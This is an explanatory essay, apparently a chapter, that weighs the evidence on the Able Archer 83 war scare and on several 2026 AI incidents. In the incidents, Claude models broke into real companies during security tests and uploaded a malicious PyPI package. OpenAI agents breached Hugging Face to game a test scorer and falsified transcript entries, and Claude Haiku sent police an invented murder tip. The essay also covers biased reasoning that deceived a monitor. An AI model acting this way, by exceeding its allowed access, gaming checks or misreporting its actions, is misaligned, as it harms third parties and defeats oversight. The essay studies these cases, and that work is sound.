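Gordievsky did make Perroots more worried. Perroots ends his memo by asking what would have happened if American forces had gone on alert, and he relies on Gordievsky for the claim that Moscow's analysts expected an attack to begin from a particular stage of NATO readiness. Perroots also wrote five years after the events, so a record of what he told other intelligence officers in early 1984 would be stronger evidence than his recollection. But the core of his memo is the Soviet alert, and his account of it doesn't depend on Gordievsky, who according to Perroots knew nothing about it. The alert also began on November 2, before the supposed telegram, so the telegram cannot have caused it.

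Sorting the evidence by origin therefore weakens the case for some parts of the story more than others. The evidence for the air alert comes from intercepted communications and satellite photographs of armed fighters. The evidence that the KGB was searching for signs of an attack comes from Gordievsky, Andropov's speeches and the conversation with Wolf. The claim that KGB headquarters thought Able Archer itself might hide an attack still depends mainly on Gordievsky.

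The KGB seems to have made the same mistake. Gordievsky recalled that station officers had to report alarming information even when they did not believe it. He later thought that the London station's reports in the summer of 1983 might have added to the alarm in Moscow. Headquarters asked for signs of an attack, officers reported them because it had asked, and headquarters could then read the reports as confirmation.

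### Beliefs and the other side's files

Miles makes a more general objection to the war-scare reading. American intelligence officers may have sincerely believed that Soviet leaders were afraid, but this does not show that they were right. Evidence of Soviet fear has to come from the Soviet side.

American files can still contain Soviet evidence. An intercepted order to arm a squadron records what a Soviet commander wanted done but not why, so American analysts had to infer the reason. They reached opposite conclusions from much the same alert. In the 1984 estimate, analysts inferred from the alert's limited scope that Moscow was calm, while the board inferred from its unusual and partly secret nature that Moscow was worried.

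Miles's own evidence has a similar weakness, because East German and Czechoslovak files are not Soviet files either. He acknowledges that they are an imperfect substitute and that the Warsaw Pact's intelligence services sometimes mistrusted each other. The East German defense minister gave his calm briefing on September 14, seven weeks before the exercise, and the detailed East German overview was also written in advance. These documents show that Soviet allies knew what NATO planned to rehearse, but not how Soviet commanders reacted to the messages they heard in November.

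Soviet statements also need careful reading, because people shape what they say to suit an audience. The same difficulty arises when inferring an AI model's beliefs from its statements. Ustinov had a reason to sound frightened in *Pravda*. Officers interviewed after the Cold War had a reason to play down any alarm, because panic over a routine exercise would have been embarrassing. When Akhromeyev called Gordievsky's claims "self-serving falsifications", he was defending the staff he had helped to lead. Private records from November 1983 would be better evidence than any of these statements, but few have come to light.

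### What remains disputed

The official historians who published the Perroots memo took a position between the two sides. In the appendix, the State Department's second *Editorial Note*, they wrote that the Soviet military "unquestionably reacted to Able Archer differently" than to earlier exercises, but that the reason "remains unclear". Two intelligence officials who answered Perroots in 1989 accepted that the alert was abnormal and that his concerns about warning were legitimate, but said nothing in his memo should change the overall judgment of Soviet intentions.

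Documents released since 2021 have not resolved this. In November 2025 the National Security Archive published a CIA report on how Warsaw Pact forces expected a nuclear war to begin. The report found that Soviet doctrine had "a strong bias for preemption", which would make a false belief about an attack more dangerous. But it did not determine how far the war scare was genuine and how far parts of the Soviet security apparatus had created or used it for their own purposes.

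The official record has become harder to use. The State Department removed the 15-page appendix from its history without notice, after courts upheld the CIA's refusal to release the original Perroots memo. The Archive has posted a copy of the deleted pages, so researchers can still read the text but cannot compare it with the original memo. Jones (2017), in an exchange titled *Able Archer 83 Less Frightening Than Many Have Claimed*, suggested that further releases might show the danger was greater. The main British intelligence report was still secret at the time. According to Miles, Gordon Barrass, who served on the committee that produced the report, has described it as reassuring.

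Several more steps would have been needed for the exercise to lead to nuclear war. Soviet officers would have had to mistake it for an attack even though they were listening to NATO's signals, and political leaders would have had to approve a strike. Neither side has produced evidence that anyone proposed one.

A more likely harm was that the two sides would keep raising their alert levels in response to each other. Kaplan writes that Minter was about to raise the American alert until Perroots recognized the danger and stopped him. In the memo, Minter only asks whether to raise it, and Perroots advises against it because he has too little evidence. The board called this advice "fortuitous, if ill-informed". Perroots was unsure what he would have recommended if he had known about the nuclear preparations in Poland.

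## Claude's break-ins to real systems during security tests in 2026

On July 30, 2026, Anthropic disclosed that its Claude models had broken into the computer systems of three organizations during security tests. On September 9 it reported a fourth case and withdrew part of its explanation of the first three. Anthropic had more evidence than historians of Able Archer, who have to infer what Soviet commanders believed from a few documents and interviews given long afterward. It had complete transcripts, including the models' written reasoning, but its first account of what the models believed still went further than the evidence allowed.

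If the harm is unauthorized access, all four cases were incidents. They were near misses only in relation to a larger harm, such as malicious software spreading to thousands of computers.

### The four cases

Every case happened during a capture-the-flag exercise, in which testers hide a piece of information on a computer and the model has to break in and find it. An outside firm, Irregular, built the exercises. Anthropic told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access, and it set no limits on where they could search. But a misunderstanding between the two companies had left the internet connection open. Anthropic ran the models without the safeguards it puts on released models because it wanted to measure their full abilities.

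Claude Opus 4.7 had to find a user's name at a fictional company. After failing for most of its run, it came across a real company with almost the same name and attacked that company's website. It did this in four runs. In the most aggressive one, according to Anthropic, it downloaded user records and deleted an account before it lost access.

Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public registry from which most Python software is installed. Fifteen outside computers installed it, and one leaked login details that the model used to enter a security company's database. The run timed out while the model was preparing another malicious package.

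An internal research model, about as capable as Mythos 5, lost its target when the exercise automatically shut that machine down. The model then searched nearby addresses and broke into one company's system. Much later, it identified the company as real and stopped.

The fourth case, from January, involved an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. The model accidentally cut off its own target and tried eight times to quit, but a configuration error had disabled the quit command. It then entered a third party's computer, changed the settings and read one person's private information. The attack ended when the model used up its allowance of text.

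Only the research model ended its attack by choice. A timeout, a lost connection and an exhausted allowance ended the others.

### What changed between July and September

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) is the July account. The September account was much longer and drew on experiments with the models. In the table, "harness" means the software that runs a test.

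| Point | July 30 | September 9 |
|---|---|---|
| Cases | Three, in six runs | Four, in seven runs |
| Earliest case | April | January |
| Transcripts searched | 141,006 | About 481 million |
| Main cause | "closer to a harness and operational failure" | An open connection, then biased reasoning and recklessness |
| Mythos 5's stated belief in a simulation | Sincere | Biased, and perhaps not entirely sincere |
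| The research model's decision to stop | A possible sign that newer models behave better | Possibly luck |
| Safeguards on released models | Would have blocked the attacks | Some would have; one would have let most of an attack through |

The July search covered runs in which Anthropic thought a model could have reached the internet. The incidents had happened because staff were wrong about which tests were offline, so the search could miss cases for the same reason. It missed the January case, which was discovered only when Anthropic assembled files for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models.

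In the wider search, software scanned all 481 million transcripts for signs of a connection, such as public internet addresses, and Claude then reviewed the 9.2 million that had them. The search found the four known cases again, which shows it could detect events of this kind, although the staff who designed it already knew what those cases looked like. It found no others, but that is weaker evidence about events that look different, and it does not rule out milder ones.

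The two accounts also differ on how much damage the models did. In July, Anthropic reported that Opus 4.7 had extracted credentials and gained access to a database, but did not mention that the model had altered records and deleted an account. Anthropic called this case the most serious in its impact, but in September it was most concerned about Mythos 5. The two rankings don't conflict, because the first is based on harm to the victims and the second on how badly the model behaved.

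The July account was closer to the truth on two small points than what Anthropic first published in September. Anthropic first wrote that the research model had penetrated several neighboring systems and that the malicious package had stayed online for about 90 minutes. A day later, it corrected these figures to one system and less than an hour. The July account had described one compromised company and a window of roughly an hour.

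### Checking the account against outside records

In *Edition 14* of the newsletter readwrite, the journalist Hakan (2026) checked the story of the package against public records. A member of an online group that tracks AI agents had identified the package. PyPI's logs showed that the registry quarantined it within 18 minutes of publication, and download statistics showed 19 downloads that day with the standard installation tool. Both figures roughly support Anthropic's account, since 19 downloads can produce 15 installations and 18 minutes is less than an hour. However, Anthropic's wording suggests a longer exposure than the log does.

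OSV's *MAL-2026-10779* (2026), an entry in a public database of malicious software, describes the package as the work of a campaign with "clearly malicious intent" and names Anthropic's AI agent as the creator. The description of the code is independent evidence of what the package could do, but the attribution probably comes from Anthropic's own disclosure. Code can establish little about motive. The entry calls the intent malicious, but Anthropic found no sign that the model was pursuing anything except the exercise.

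Accounts differ on who stopped the package. Anthropic credited PyPI's automatic security systems, while Heute's *KI außer Kontrolle* (2026) credited a cybersecurity expert from Vienna. Its headline described him as preventing a "digital inferno". Both could have played a part if the expert reported the package and PyPI's software then acted on it.

Hakan estimated how bad the "inferno" could have been. A genuine package with a similar name had about 778,000 downloads that day. If one percent of them had gone to the malicious package instead, it could have stolen about 7,800 sets of credentials. But this assumes PyPI would have left the package up all day. At an even rate, the genuine package would have had about 9,700 downloads in 18 minutes, one percent of which is 97. The one percent is also a guess. Anthropic believes all 15 computers belonged to security companies that deliberately install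 new packages to inspect them, so there is no evidence that any ordinary user installed the malicious one. The quick quarantine kept this incident from becoming much larger, and Anthropic had no control over that quarantine.

### Why the July account erred

In July, Anthropic concluded that the models had attacked real systems because they thought the systems were part of the exercise, which it called arguably reasonable. Its main evidence was the models' own written reasoning, in which Mythos 5 regularly described the real internet as a simulation. Unlike most of the testimony in the nuclear cases, this reasoning was recorded at the time, but it still comes from the party whose conduct is in question. In September, Anthropic wrote that it should have avoided "such strong claims about what Claude believed" when it had only Claude's word for it.

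Haste contributed to the account's claims about what the models believed. Anthropic began its review on July 23, after OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken into the AI platform Hugging Face. Anthropic identified the three cases the next day and published its account six days later. Early publication was useful to other companies with similar tests, but Anthropic could have reported what the models wrote and left open what they believed without publishing any later.

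The July account already included evidence against its conclusion. Early in its run, Mythos 5 wrote that publishing the package on the real internet would be "NOT okay". It then persuaded itself that the internet was not real, partly because the computers it reached gave the year as 2026, which was the correct year. Opus 4.7 recognized that its target was a real company and kept attacking, so a belief that it was in a simulation cannot explain its behavior.

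The fourth case fits the July explanation even less well. The early Opus 4.6 never described its surroundings as simulated. It assumed that the computers it found belonged to the exercise, and only 1 percent of its reasoning passages mentioned that they might have an unrelated owner.

One of Anthropic's automated monitors, which reviews transcripts after a run, failed in the same way as the July account. It flagged only about 1 percent of Mythos 5's actions when it could read the model's reasoning, but about 50 percent when researchers removed the reasoning and left the instructions, actions and results. The model's talk of a simulation had made the attack look harmless. The same problem could have affected the search of 481 million transcripts, where Claude was the reviewer, but that search found the Mythos 5 case despite the same reasoning.

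Anthropic still accepts the operational explanation, that the incidents would not have happened if the exercises had been offline as intended. Both explanations can be right, because two barriers failed: the isolation of the test and the restraint of the model. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* said in September that "the cause was not a model deciding to break out". That is accurate about how the models reached the internet, but it does not explain what they did there.

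Tests by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, help to assess the two barriers separately. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the institute deliberately gave Mythos 5 internet access. In 9 of 43 runs, the model took actions outside the scope of the test that affected real people and organizations. Because the access was deliberate, a misconfigured connection cannot explain those actions. As with the Hawaiian missile alert, the remedy depends on the cause. Better isolation would have been enough if the models had only been mistaken about where they were, but a model that ignores signs of real harm also needs different training.

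### What Mythos 5 could recognize

For the September account, Anthropic tested whether Mythos 5 had been honestly mistaken. Researchers showed each result the model had received during its run to a separate copy of the model, without the earlier context. The copies judged 79 percent of the results to come from real systems. During the run, the model had clearly identified such evidence as real in only three places, about 1 percent of its actions. It had treated the results as part of a simulation in 72 percent of its actions and had not addressed the question in the rest.

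Mythos 5 could evidently recognize the evidence. But the comparison somewhat exaggerates its bias, because the researchers asked the copies directly whether each result was real, which nobody had asked the original. Anthropic had also told the original that it was offline, which gave it a legitimate reason to expect a simulation.

The researchers also paused the transcript at many points and asked the model whether its actions might affect real systems. Shortly after it committed to uploading the package, about 88 percent of its answers acknowledged that they might. The share fell to about 15 percent by action 250 and was close to zero by the time the model published the package, around action 1,400. Evidence that the internet was real grew over the same period, so an unbiased reader should have become more worried.

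The model's answers also depended on who it was told would read them. It acknowledged possible harm in 13 percent of ordinary answers and 27 percent of those it was told were private. When it conceded some chance of harm and the researchers asked why it was continuing, in 56 percent of cases it went back to claiming it was certain that everything was simulated, and in 7 percent it stopped or reduced its actions. These figures call for some caution because Anthropic found that small changes in a question's wording changed the replies.

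Further tests examined activations, the numbers a model computes internally as it processes text. One tool turns activations into short English descriptions. Mythos 5 referred to a simulation in 234 actions, and the descriptions for 44 of them indicated that the surroundings were real. Another tool found internal signs of uncertainty at 11.6 percent of positions where the model wrote about a simulation, compared with 8.2 percent in comparison text. The first tool can produce false descriptions, and Anthropic treats both results as weak evidence.

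These tests are evidence against a simple honest mistake. They do not establish that Mythos 5 knew the truth and lied, and Anthropic found no evidence that the model was explicitly aware of misleading anyone. Anthropic's term "biased reasoning" describes a possibility between the two, in which a model interprets each piece of evidence in whatever way lets it continue the task.

### Rerunning the models with edited evidence

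A model's statements cannot show what caused its actions, so Anthropic also used resampling, this time changing a detail in the transcript before each rerun. An AI grader then judged whether the model still took the harmful action. The table gives the main results.

| Model | What researchers changed | What the model did |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | Added hints that the internet was real | Continued in about 45% of reruns, as it did without the hints |
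| Mythos 5 | Added a plain statement that a host was on the public internet | Never continued by the same route; looked for a simulated one in 22% |
| Mythos 5 | Added a reminder of the permitted targets just before the action | Stopped in 90% |
| Mythos 5 | Put the same reminder three turns earlier | Stopped in 40% |
| Opus 4.7 | Nothing | Engaged with the real site in 69% |
| Opus 4.7 | Added a record showing that the business was real | Engaged in 67% |
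| Opus 4.7 | Added a notice on the site forbidding access | Engaged in 23%, mostly only reading |
| Opus 4.7 | Added a note from the operator forbidding access | Never engaged |

The hints raised the share of reruns in which Mythos 5 wrote that the target might be real from about 11 to 88 percent, but it went ahead just as often. Anthropic infers that awareness of possible harm was not enough to stop the model. A related result makes this inference less certain. When researchers asked the model afterwards whether its actions might affect real people or systems, it acknowledged this possibility in 17 percent of its answers with the hints and 10 percent without them, a difference within the margin of error. If the hints barely changed the model's answers about harm, it is less surprising that they did not change its behavior.

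The reminders had the clearest effect. A few turns of the model's own activity weakened an explicit instruction, and Anthropic saw the same pattern with Opus 4.7 and the research model. This would also explain why Mythos 5 acknowledged possible harm early in its run but later stopped.

Opus 4.7, by contrast, knew that the company was real but assumed that the organizers had arranged for the company to take part. When researchers asked whether it had authorization, it said yes in 75 percent of samples. When they then asked who had granted the authorization, it conceded every time that it had none. It almost never asked unprompted whether it was authorized, though doing so would probably have prevented the attack.

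### The model that stopped

In July, Anthropic listed the research model's decision to stop as one of its reasons for "cautious optimism". Because this was its newest model, Anthropic suggested that more advanced models might respond better, but it cautioned that three isolated cases were not a controlled comparison.

Researchers later restarted the model from the point where it had recognized the company and let it take up to ten more actions. It backed off in only 5.5 percent of these reruns.

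The model's decision to back off was not pure chance, however. When researchers replaced the company's name with a fictional one, the model never backed off, so the real name contributed. When they began its reasoning with a statement that the target was real, it always backed off. Even a neutral opening raised the rate to 14 percent, which suggests that the 5.5 percent figure depends partly on how researchers set up the rerun.

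A model that rarely stops within ten actions may still stop later. If every further stretch of ten actions brought an independent 5.5 percent chance of stopping, the probability that the model was still attacking after *n* stretches would be 0.945^*n*, or about one half after 12 stretches (120 actions). But if a model that has argued itself into continuing tends to repeat the argument, the stretches are not independent and the attack could last much longer. Anthropic does not know which description is closer to the truth. The experiment with reminders gives some reason to expect the longer attack, since the models became harder to stop as their own activity accumulated.

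Letting the research model quit was simpler than relying on its judgment, and it worked better. In another experiment, researchers told the model that it could quit without penalty if a fault had made the task impossible. When they restarted it from the point where its target disappeared, it quit within four turns every time. The early Opus 4.6 had also tried to quit, so a working exit might have prevented two of the four break-ins.

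### Replicating the incidents in a simulation

Seven runs are too few to compare models, so Anthropic built artificial versions of the exercise. An AI system simulated the environment, including an internet, and set a task that the model could solve only by going outside the permitted area. Researchers counted a run as severely harmful if the model faked an identity, planted malicious software, deceived a person or broke into a third party's system. In a test of 150 runs, Mythos 5 did at least one of these things in 82 percent, compared with 31 percent for the newer Opus 5 and 33 percent for Mythos 5.1.

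The newer models are an improvement on Mythos 5, as Anthropic says, but the older Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7 scored lower still, at 21 and 22 percent. Opus 4.7 had attacked a real company in four separate runs, so a relatively low score in the replication offers little reassurance about real systems.

A more basic limit of the replication is that it is a simulation, so a model that treats its surroundings as fake is correct and may be harmless for that reason. In every run that Anthropic counted as severely harmful, the model had written that something was fake. Mythos 5 usually treated the whole environment as simulated, and otherwise treated the computers as real but the people as bots or actors. The system that ran the test also tried to provoke bad behavior, so the percentages are probably higher than a fixed test would give. They are better for comparing models than for predicting how often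 a model would attack a real system.

Anthropic's figures support its description of Mythos 5 as an outlier only in the capture-the-flag replication. In a test of whether models would try to escape from a restricted environment, Mythos 5 tried in 59 percent of runs and the older Sonnet 4.6 in 70 percent. On a test of biased reasoning, scored from 1 to 10 with 10 the worst, Mythos 5 averaged about 4, slightly better than Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8. Biased reasoning alone therefore does not explain why Mythos 5 did so much worse than the two Opus models in the replication.

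Anthropic found no single cause in its training, but it now calls leaving out one set of exercises a mistake. These exercises reward a model for accepting that a legitimate obstacle has made a task impossible. Anthropic had trained two versions of Mythos 5, one with the exercises and one without. Staff found the version without them more usable, and Anthropic released that one. It later took a copy of Mythos 5 from midway through training and trained it with more of these exercises. That copy averaged about 2.8 on the test of biased reasoning.

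### An investigation by the developer

Anthropic made the models, commissioned the exercises, designed the experiments and decided what to publish. It also sells the newer models that performed better in the comparisons. AI graders classified most of the results, and staff could not check all of them by hand.

Some of the findings are more credible because they count against Anthropic, which had no obvious reason to invent the training decision it regretted, the weakness in its monitor or the reruns that overturned its most reassuring example. Anthropic has also published the transcript of the Mythos 5 run, which Hakan puts at 1,022 pages. Outsiders can use it to check how Anthropic describes the model's reasoning, but they cannot repeat the study of activations without access to the model.

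METR is supposed to provide an independent check. In September, Anthropic announced an agreement that gives METR access to transcripts from beyond the period of the incidents and lets employees share confidential information with it. The initial term was eight weeks and could be extended. If it began around the time of the announcement, it ended in early November. METR does not appear to have published any findings on the four cases.

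Two other METR publications from that autumn are easy to mistake for the results. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, worked only from the company's risk report. Anthropic could have vetoed the review, but made no redactions. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concerns how much AI is speeding up the company's research. METR had much greater access for that assessment, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR kept the right to disclose that redactions had occurred and whether its findings depended on them. Anyone reporting on the break-ins would need at least the same right, or readers could not tell how much of the evidence they were missing.

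After the Hugging Face intrusion, METR had set out what an independent investigation should cover. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations* lists several questions about causes, including whether particular training runs had reinforced the misbehavior and whether the developer's planned remedies would work. METR also wanted investigators to run the models themselves, read complete transcripts and interview staff, and it expected a full inquiry to take weeks or months. For the Claude cases, the most useful checks would be to rerun the research model again with different settings and to examine the January case, which Anthropic has studied much less closely than the others.

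## Three AI reports from different kinds of source

Anthropic holds almost all the evidence about Claude's break-ins, so outsiders can check little of its account without its help. Three other AI reports differ in who has the evidence. A US Air Force colonel described a drone that attacked its own operator in a simulation, and no record of that simulation has come to light. OpenAI and the AI platform Hugging Face each had logs of the same intrusion. Police in Philadelphia had an AI model's false tip in their files for more than eleven weeks without knowing it.

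### The drone that attacked its operator

On May 23 and 24, 2023, the Royal Aeronautical Society, a professional body for aerospace, held a conference in London on air combat. Colonel Tucker Hamilton, who was in charge of testing AI for the US Air Force, spoke there. *Highlights from the RAeS Future Combat Air & Space Capabilities Summit* (Robinson and Bridgewater, 2023) covers his talk and those of nearly 70 other speakers.

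In the passage that became famous, they described "one simulated test" in which an AI-controlled drone had to find and destroy anti-aircraft missile sites, while a human made the final decision on each strike. Training had rewarded the drone for destroying the sites. It came to treat the human's refusals as interference and "attacked the operator in the simulation". Willison (2023) quoted the passage on his blog on June 1. News outlets ran headlines about an AI drone that had "killed" its operator, which readers could easily mistake for reports of a real death.

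Air Force spokesperson Ann Stefanek quickly denied the story, telling the news site Insider that the service had not run any such simulation. Hamilton then told the Society that he "mis-spoke" and had been describing a thought experiment from outside the military. He said the Air Force had never run it, but he still thought the outcome was plausible. Willison added a note to the quotation with this correction.

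The Air Force and Hamilton both had reasons to want the story forgotten, so the denial and the correction don't prove that there was no simulation. But the original passage gives no date, place, simulator or number of runs, which a reader could have noticed before the denial. Training a drone in simulation would also have produced code and logs, and colleagues would have remembered it. None of this evidence seems to have surfaced, though the military could have classified it. Hamilton was the only source for the event, so nothing supported it once he withdrew the claim. John Bordne, the only named witness to the launch order on Okinawa, at least stood by his account.

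Many people repeated the passage, but they all took it from the same page. *AI and the military*, a forum thread, has the same wording as Willison's quotation, so the two count as one source. These copies still show what the Society first published. An outsider can verify that wording and the retraction, but not whether Hamilton presented the story as a real test or the summary made it sound like one. A recording of the talk, if one exists, would settle that.

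Only an argument about a hazard remains. If training rewards a system only for destroying targets, it may also reinforce any behavior that stops a human from cancelling strikes. That argument depends on how training works, and Hamilton's talk made it neither stronger nor weaker. The story adds no evidence about how often such behavior occurs, so it doesn't belong in any count of incidents or near misses.

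### The intrusion at Hugging Face

Hugging Face hosts AI models and datasets that anyone can download. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on July 16, reported that the company had detected and stopped an intrusion earlier that week. An autonomous AI system had carried out the attack over a weekend, and Hugging Face had a log of more than 17,000 of the system's actions. The company didn't know which model was responsible, but suggested it was either a commercial model with its safeguards bypassed or an unrestricted model that anyone could download.

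Both guesses were wrong. On July 21, OpenAI (2026) disclosed that the attackers were its own models. They had left an isolated environment during ExploitGym, a test of hacking ability, and entered Hugging Face's systems. After describing the attack, OpenAI wrote that its security team "discovered this anomalous activity internally". It also credited Hugging Face with detecting and stopping the activity on its own systems. A reader could easily have concluded that both companies had caught the attack.

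OpenAI's August 26 technical report gives a different account. The models were inside Hugging Face's systems from July 11 to 13. On July 17, the day after Hugging Face's announcement, OpenAI contacted the company as a customer to ask whether the breach had affected OpenAI's data. OpenAI's own alert came on July 19, six days after the intrusion ended. It concerned activity inside OpenAI's network that had not contributed to the attack, and staff at first did not connect it to the attack.

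The connection emerged on July 20, when OpenAI's staff found Hugging Face login credentials among files that the models had stored with an outside service and asked Hugging Face to replace them. Hugging Face had already replaced two of them after its own investigation. Its investigators had also found the address of an OpenAI server and the same storage account. In *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, Willison (2026) drew on OpenAI's August talk at a security conference and concluded that OpenAI learned from this exchange that it was responsible.

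Hugging Face therefore detected the intrusion, while OpenAI detected something else and traced it back. OpenAI's July sentence is defensible if "this anomalous activity" means the models' behavior in general, but the sentence directly follows a description of the attack on Hugging Face's servers.

The match on July 20 is the best evidence that both companies were describing the same event, because each had found the same credentials and storage account before they shared their findings. Hugging Face also wrote its first announcement before it knew whose models were involved, so OpenAI could not have influenced it. The longer report that Hugging Face published in late July is less independent because OpenAI contributed to it (Fortune, 2026).

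| Point | Hugging Face, July 16 | OpenAI, July 21 | Later accounts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time of the intrusion | A weekend | No dates | July 11 to 13, after preparations that began on July 8 or 9 |
| Models | Unknown | GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable "pre-release model" | About 95% of the agents used an internal research model not meant for release |
| What they reached | Some internal datasets and several credentials | Test solutions in a production database | Also four private code repositories |
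| Purpose | Not discussed | To get the test's solutions | Mainly to learn how the test was scored |

The two companies' dates agree well. July 11 and 12 were a Saturday and a Sunday, as Hugging Face's first account implies. Dubach's *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* reports that Hugging Face dates the first action it recovered to 2:28 a.m. UTC on July 9. OpenAI says the models reached the internet on July 8. At 2:28 a.m. UTC it was still the evening of July 8 in California, so the two dates need not conflict.

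Hugging Face initially reported that it had found no evidence of tampering with its public models and that its published software was clean. OpenAI later disclosed that its models had altered one of Hugging Face's private code repositories and proposed a change, which never reached a release. Both statements can be true, but readers of the first would not have known about the altered repository. The intrusion was an incident if the harm being assessed is unauthorized access, but a near miss if the harm is altered software reaching Hugging Face's users.

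### Warnings before the intrusion

OpenAI's August report also put the start of events two months earlier. Around May 26 an internal team had noticed models using the internet without permission and leaving messages for one another. On June 27 a monitoring tool raised an alert, which responders traced to an ExploitGym run. The on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the run. On July 5 responders found that models had taken administrator-level control of an internal service, and the responders shut it down. OpenAI resumed its hacking tests on July 7, and the models were back on the internet the next day.

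Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) put the earlier signs in its headline. In July, OpenAI had described the test environment as "highly isolated" and had not mentioned those signs. OpenAI may not have connected them by then, since it reports that the leaders responsible for incident response had not understood the significance of the models' messages. It now concedes that some early signals could have led to a faster response.

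Readers cannot confirm any of these warnings from Hugging Face's logs because the warnings all occurred inside OpenAI. They are still fairly credible, since OpenAI had little reason to invent missed alerts. It is harder to judge whether the list is complete.

### What the outside reviewers could check

In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) describe six days of work at OpenAI's offices, where they examined part of the company's evidence. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, and Greenblatt is chief scientist of Redwood Research, an AI safety organization. OpenAI didn't pay them. They analyzed about 1,300 transcripts and a copy of the messages that the agents (separate running copies of the models) had left for one another. About 1,200 agents had sent more than 70,000 messages and files, and roughly 700 of those agents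 took part in the attack.

The review changed OpenAI's account of the motive. OpenAI had said in July that the models were trying to get the test's solutions. The reviewers concluded that the agents were mainly trying to find out how the automated scorer worked, so that they could trick it into passing them on tasks that were often impossible. They also found that agents had recognized the attack as unethical and outside their task. Hugging Face could not have established any of this, because its logs record what the agents did and took, but not their reasoning.

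Their findings depended heavily on how much data they received. The original plan was for two days and a selected set of about 285 transcripts. OpenAI invited them back twice to address gaps in the data, which led them to significantly expand and revise their report. If they had published after the first visit, their account would have been less complete, and readers might not have known.

The final set of transcripts still had gaps. Most were missing a small part of the agent's activity, and none recorded when individual actions happened, so the reviewers had to reconstruct the times. In about 7 percent, agents had falsified some entries about their own actions. The reviewers found only small, obvious experiments, but could not rule out subtler falsifications. If the AI system under investigation can write to a transcript, that transcript can be a less secure record than the American deck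 logs, which the crew of B-59 had no way to alter.

Wijk and colleagues had far too much text for three people to read, so they used GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models in the attack, for much of the analysis. They report that it made errors and often adopted the point of view of the agents whose transcripts it was reading. They could not run the main research model, so they could not resample it.

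OpenAI could redact any non-public information from the review. The reviewers state that it removed nothing important to their conclusions apart from the redactions they mention. The agreed scope restricted the review more, because it excluded the extent of the damage, the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards and OpenAI's own investigation. The reviewers also did not see the company's report before publication. Their work therefore doesn't confirm the alert of July 19 or the handling of the earlier warnings. OpenAI also had CrowdStrike, a security company, validate key findings, but CrowdStrike was acting as OpenAI's adviser.

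A member of the public can compare the published accounts but has no access to either company's logs. Hugging Face can check what OpenAI has published about the July 20 exchange and the stolen data, and OpenAI knows this.

### The false tip in Philadelphia

Late on July 18, 2026, Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models, filled in a form on PhillyUnsolvedMurders.com, where the Philadelphia police collect tips about open homicide cases. Anthropic had told it to invent and carry out example tasks on randomly chosen webpages. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) quotes the tip from Anthropic's report. The model wrote that it recalled "seeing someone matching the description" near the street named on the page, though the page had no description of the killer.

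Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), published on October 9, covers this case and several others, including models that got around a fee to reach data. Anthropic did not name the organizations, partly at their request, but the police identified themselves. CBS News' *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"* (2026) quotes a police statement that refers to Anthropic's report as still to come. Outsiders could not have compared the two accounts without that statement.

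The accounts agree on the main facts. Both date the tip to July 18, and the police found it in the website's records after Anthropic told them about it on October 7. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that the site had marked the tip as spam and never forwarded it to the police. No detective appears to have worked on it. If the harm is a misdirected murder investigation, this was a near miss, and the spam marking was the barrier.

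It is less clear why that barrier worked. Fortune describes the tip as marked spam, but Novaknown's *Claude Was Told Not to Submit Anything Destructive* (2026) reports that the notification email went to spam. If a filter correctly classified the text as worthless, it worked as intended. If the email system was misfiling messages from the website, it could have sent genuine tips to spam too, and the police would have a separate hazard to fix. Detectives would want to know how many other tips were marked as spam.

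The police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting the tip "unacceptable". *Police Furious After an Anthropic AI Model Submitted a Bogus Tip* (Landymore, 2026) also emphasizes that the police heard nothing for months. Novaknown dates Anthropic's discovery of the tip in its logs to September 28. If that is right, Anthropic took 72 days to notice the tip and another nine to tell the police. A reporting deadline that runs from discovery would have affected only the nine days, and only better monitoring could have shortened the 72 days before that.

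Anthropic judged that the cases in its report had "minimal real-world impact" and were much less severe than the break-ins it had disclosed in July and September. The police complaint is compatible with this judgment, because Anthropic was assessing the resulting harm, while the police were objecting to how long it took to find out and to false information reaching a murder inquiry at all.

The model showed poor judgment but did not clearly break a rule, though Novaknown's headline suggests that it disobeyed an order. Anthropic had forbidden it to buy anything, open or log in to an account, give personal details or send anything destructive, but not to send forms in general. An invented tip about a murder could reasonably count as destructive. The case also fits poorly with Anthropic's explanation, quoted in Fortune, that most of the behaviors came from "persistence", in which Claude works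 around a restriction when it can't complete a task. Nothing seems to have blocked the model in Philadelphia. The remedy is probably different too, since the instructions could have ruled out form submissions. Anthropic went further and turned off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it could confirm that its monitoring reliably caught such behavior.

Anthropic has the transcript, which includes the model's instructions and actions, and the police have the stored tip. A journalist could ask the police for the tip's text and time and compare them with Anthropic's quotation. This wouldn't require access to Anthropic, but the police might refuse because the murder is unsolved.

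### How the three reports compare

| | Drone story | Hugging Face intrusion | Philadelphia tip |
|---|---|---|---|
| Records of the event | None known | Attack logs, transcripts and agents' messages | Test transcript and stored tip |
| Who holds them | Nobody, as far as is known | Hugging Face and OpenAI | Anthropic and the police |
| What an outsider can verify | The published claim and its retraction | Whether the two companies' accounts agree | Whether the police and Anthropic describe the same tip |
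| Who first recognized the event | Nobody | Hugging Face | Anthropic |

Missing evidence means something different in each case. The people running a real drone simulation would have known about it, so the lack of any other witness counts against Hamilton's original story. The lack of a complaint from Philadelphia between July and October was not evidence that Claude had behaved well, because nobody there knew of anything to complain about.

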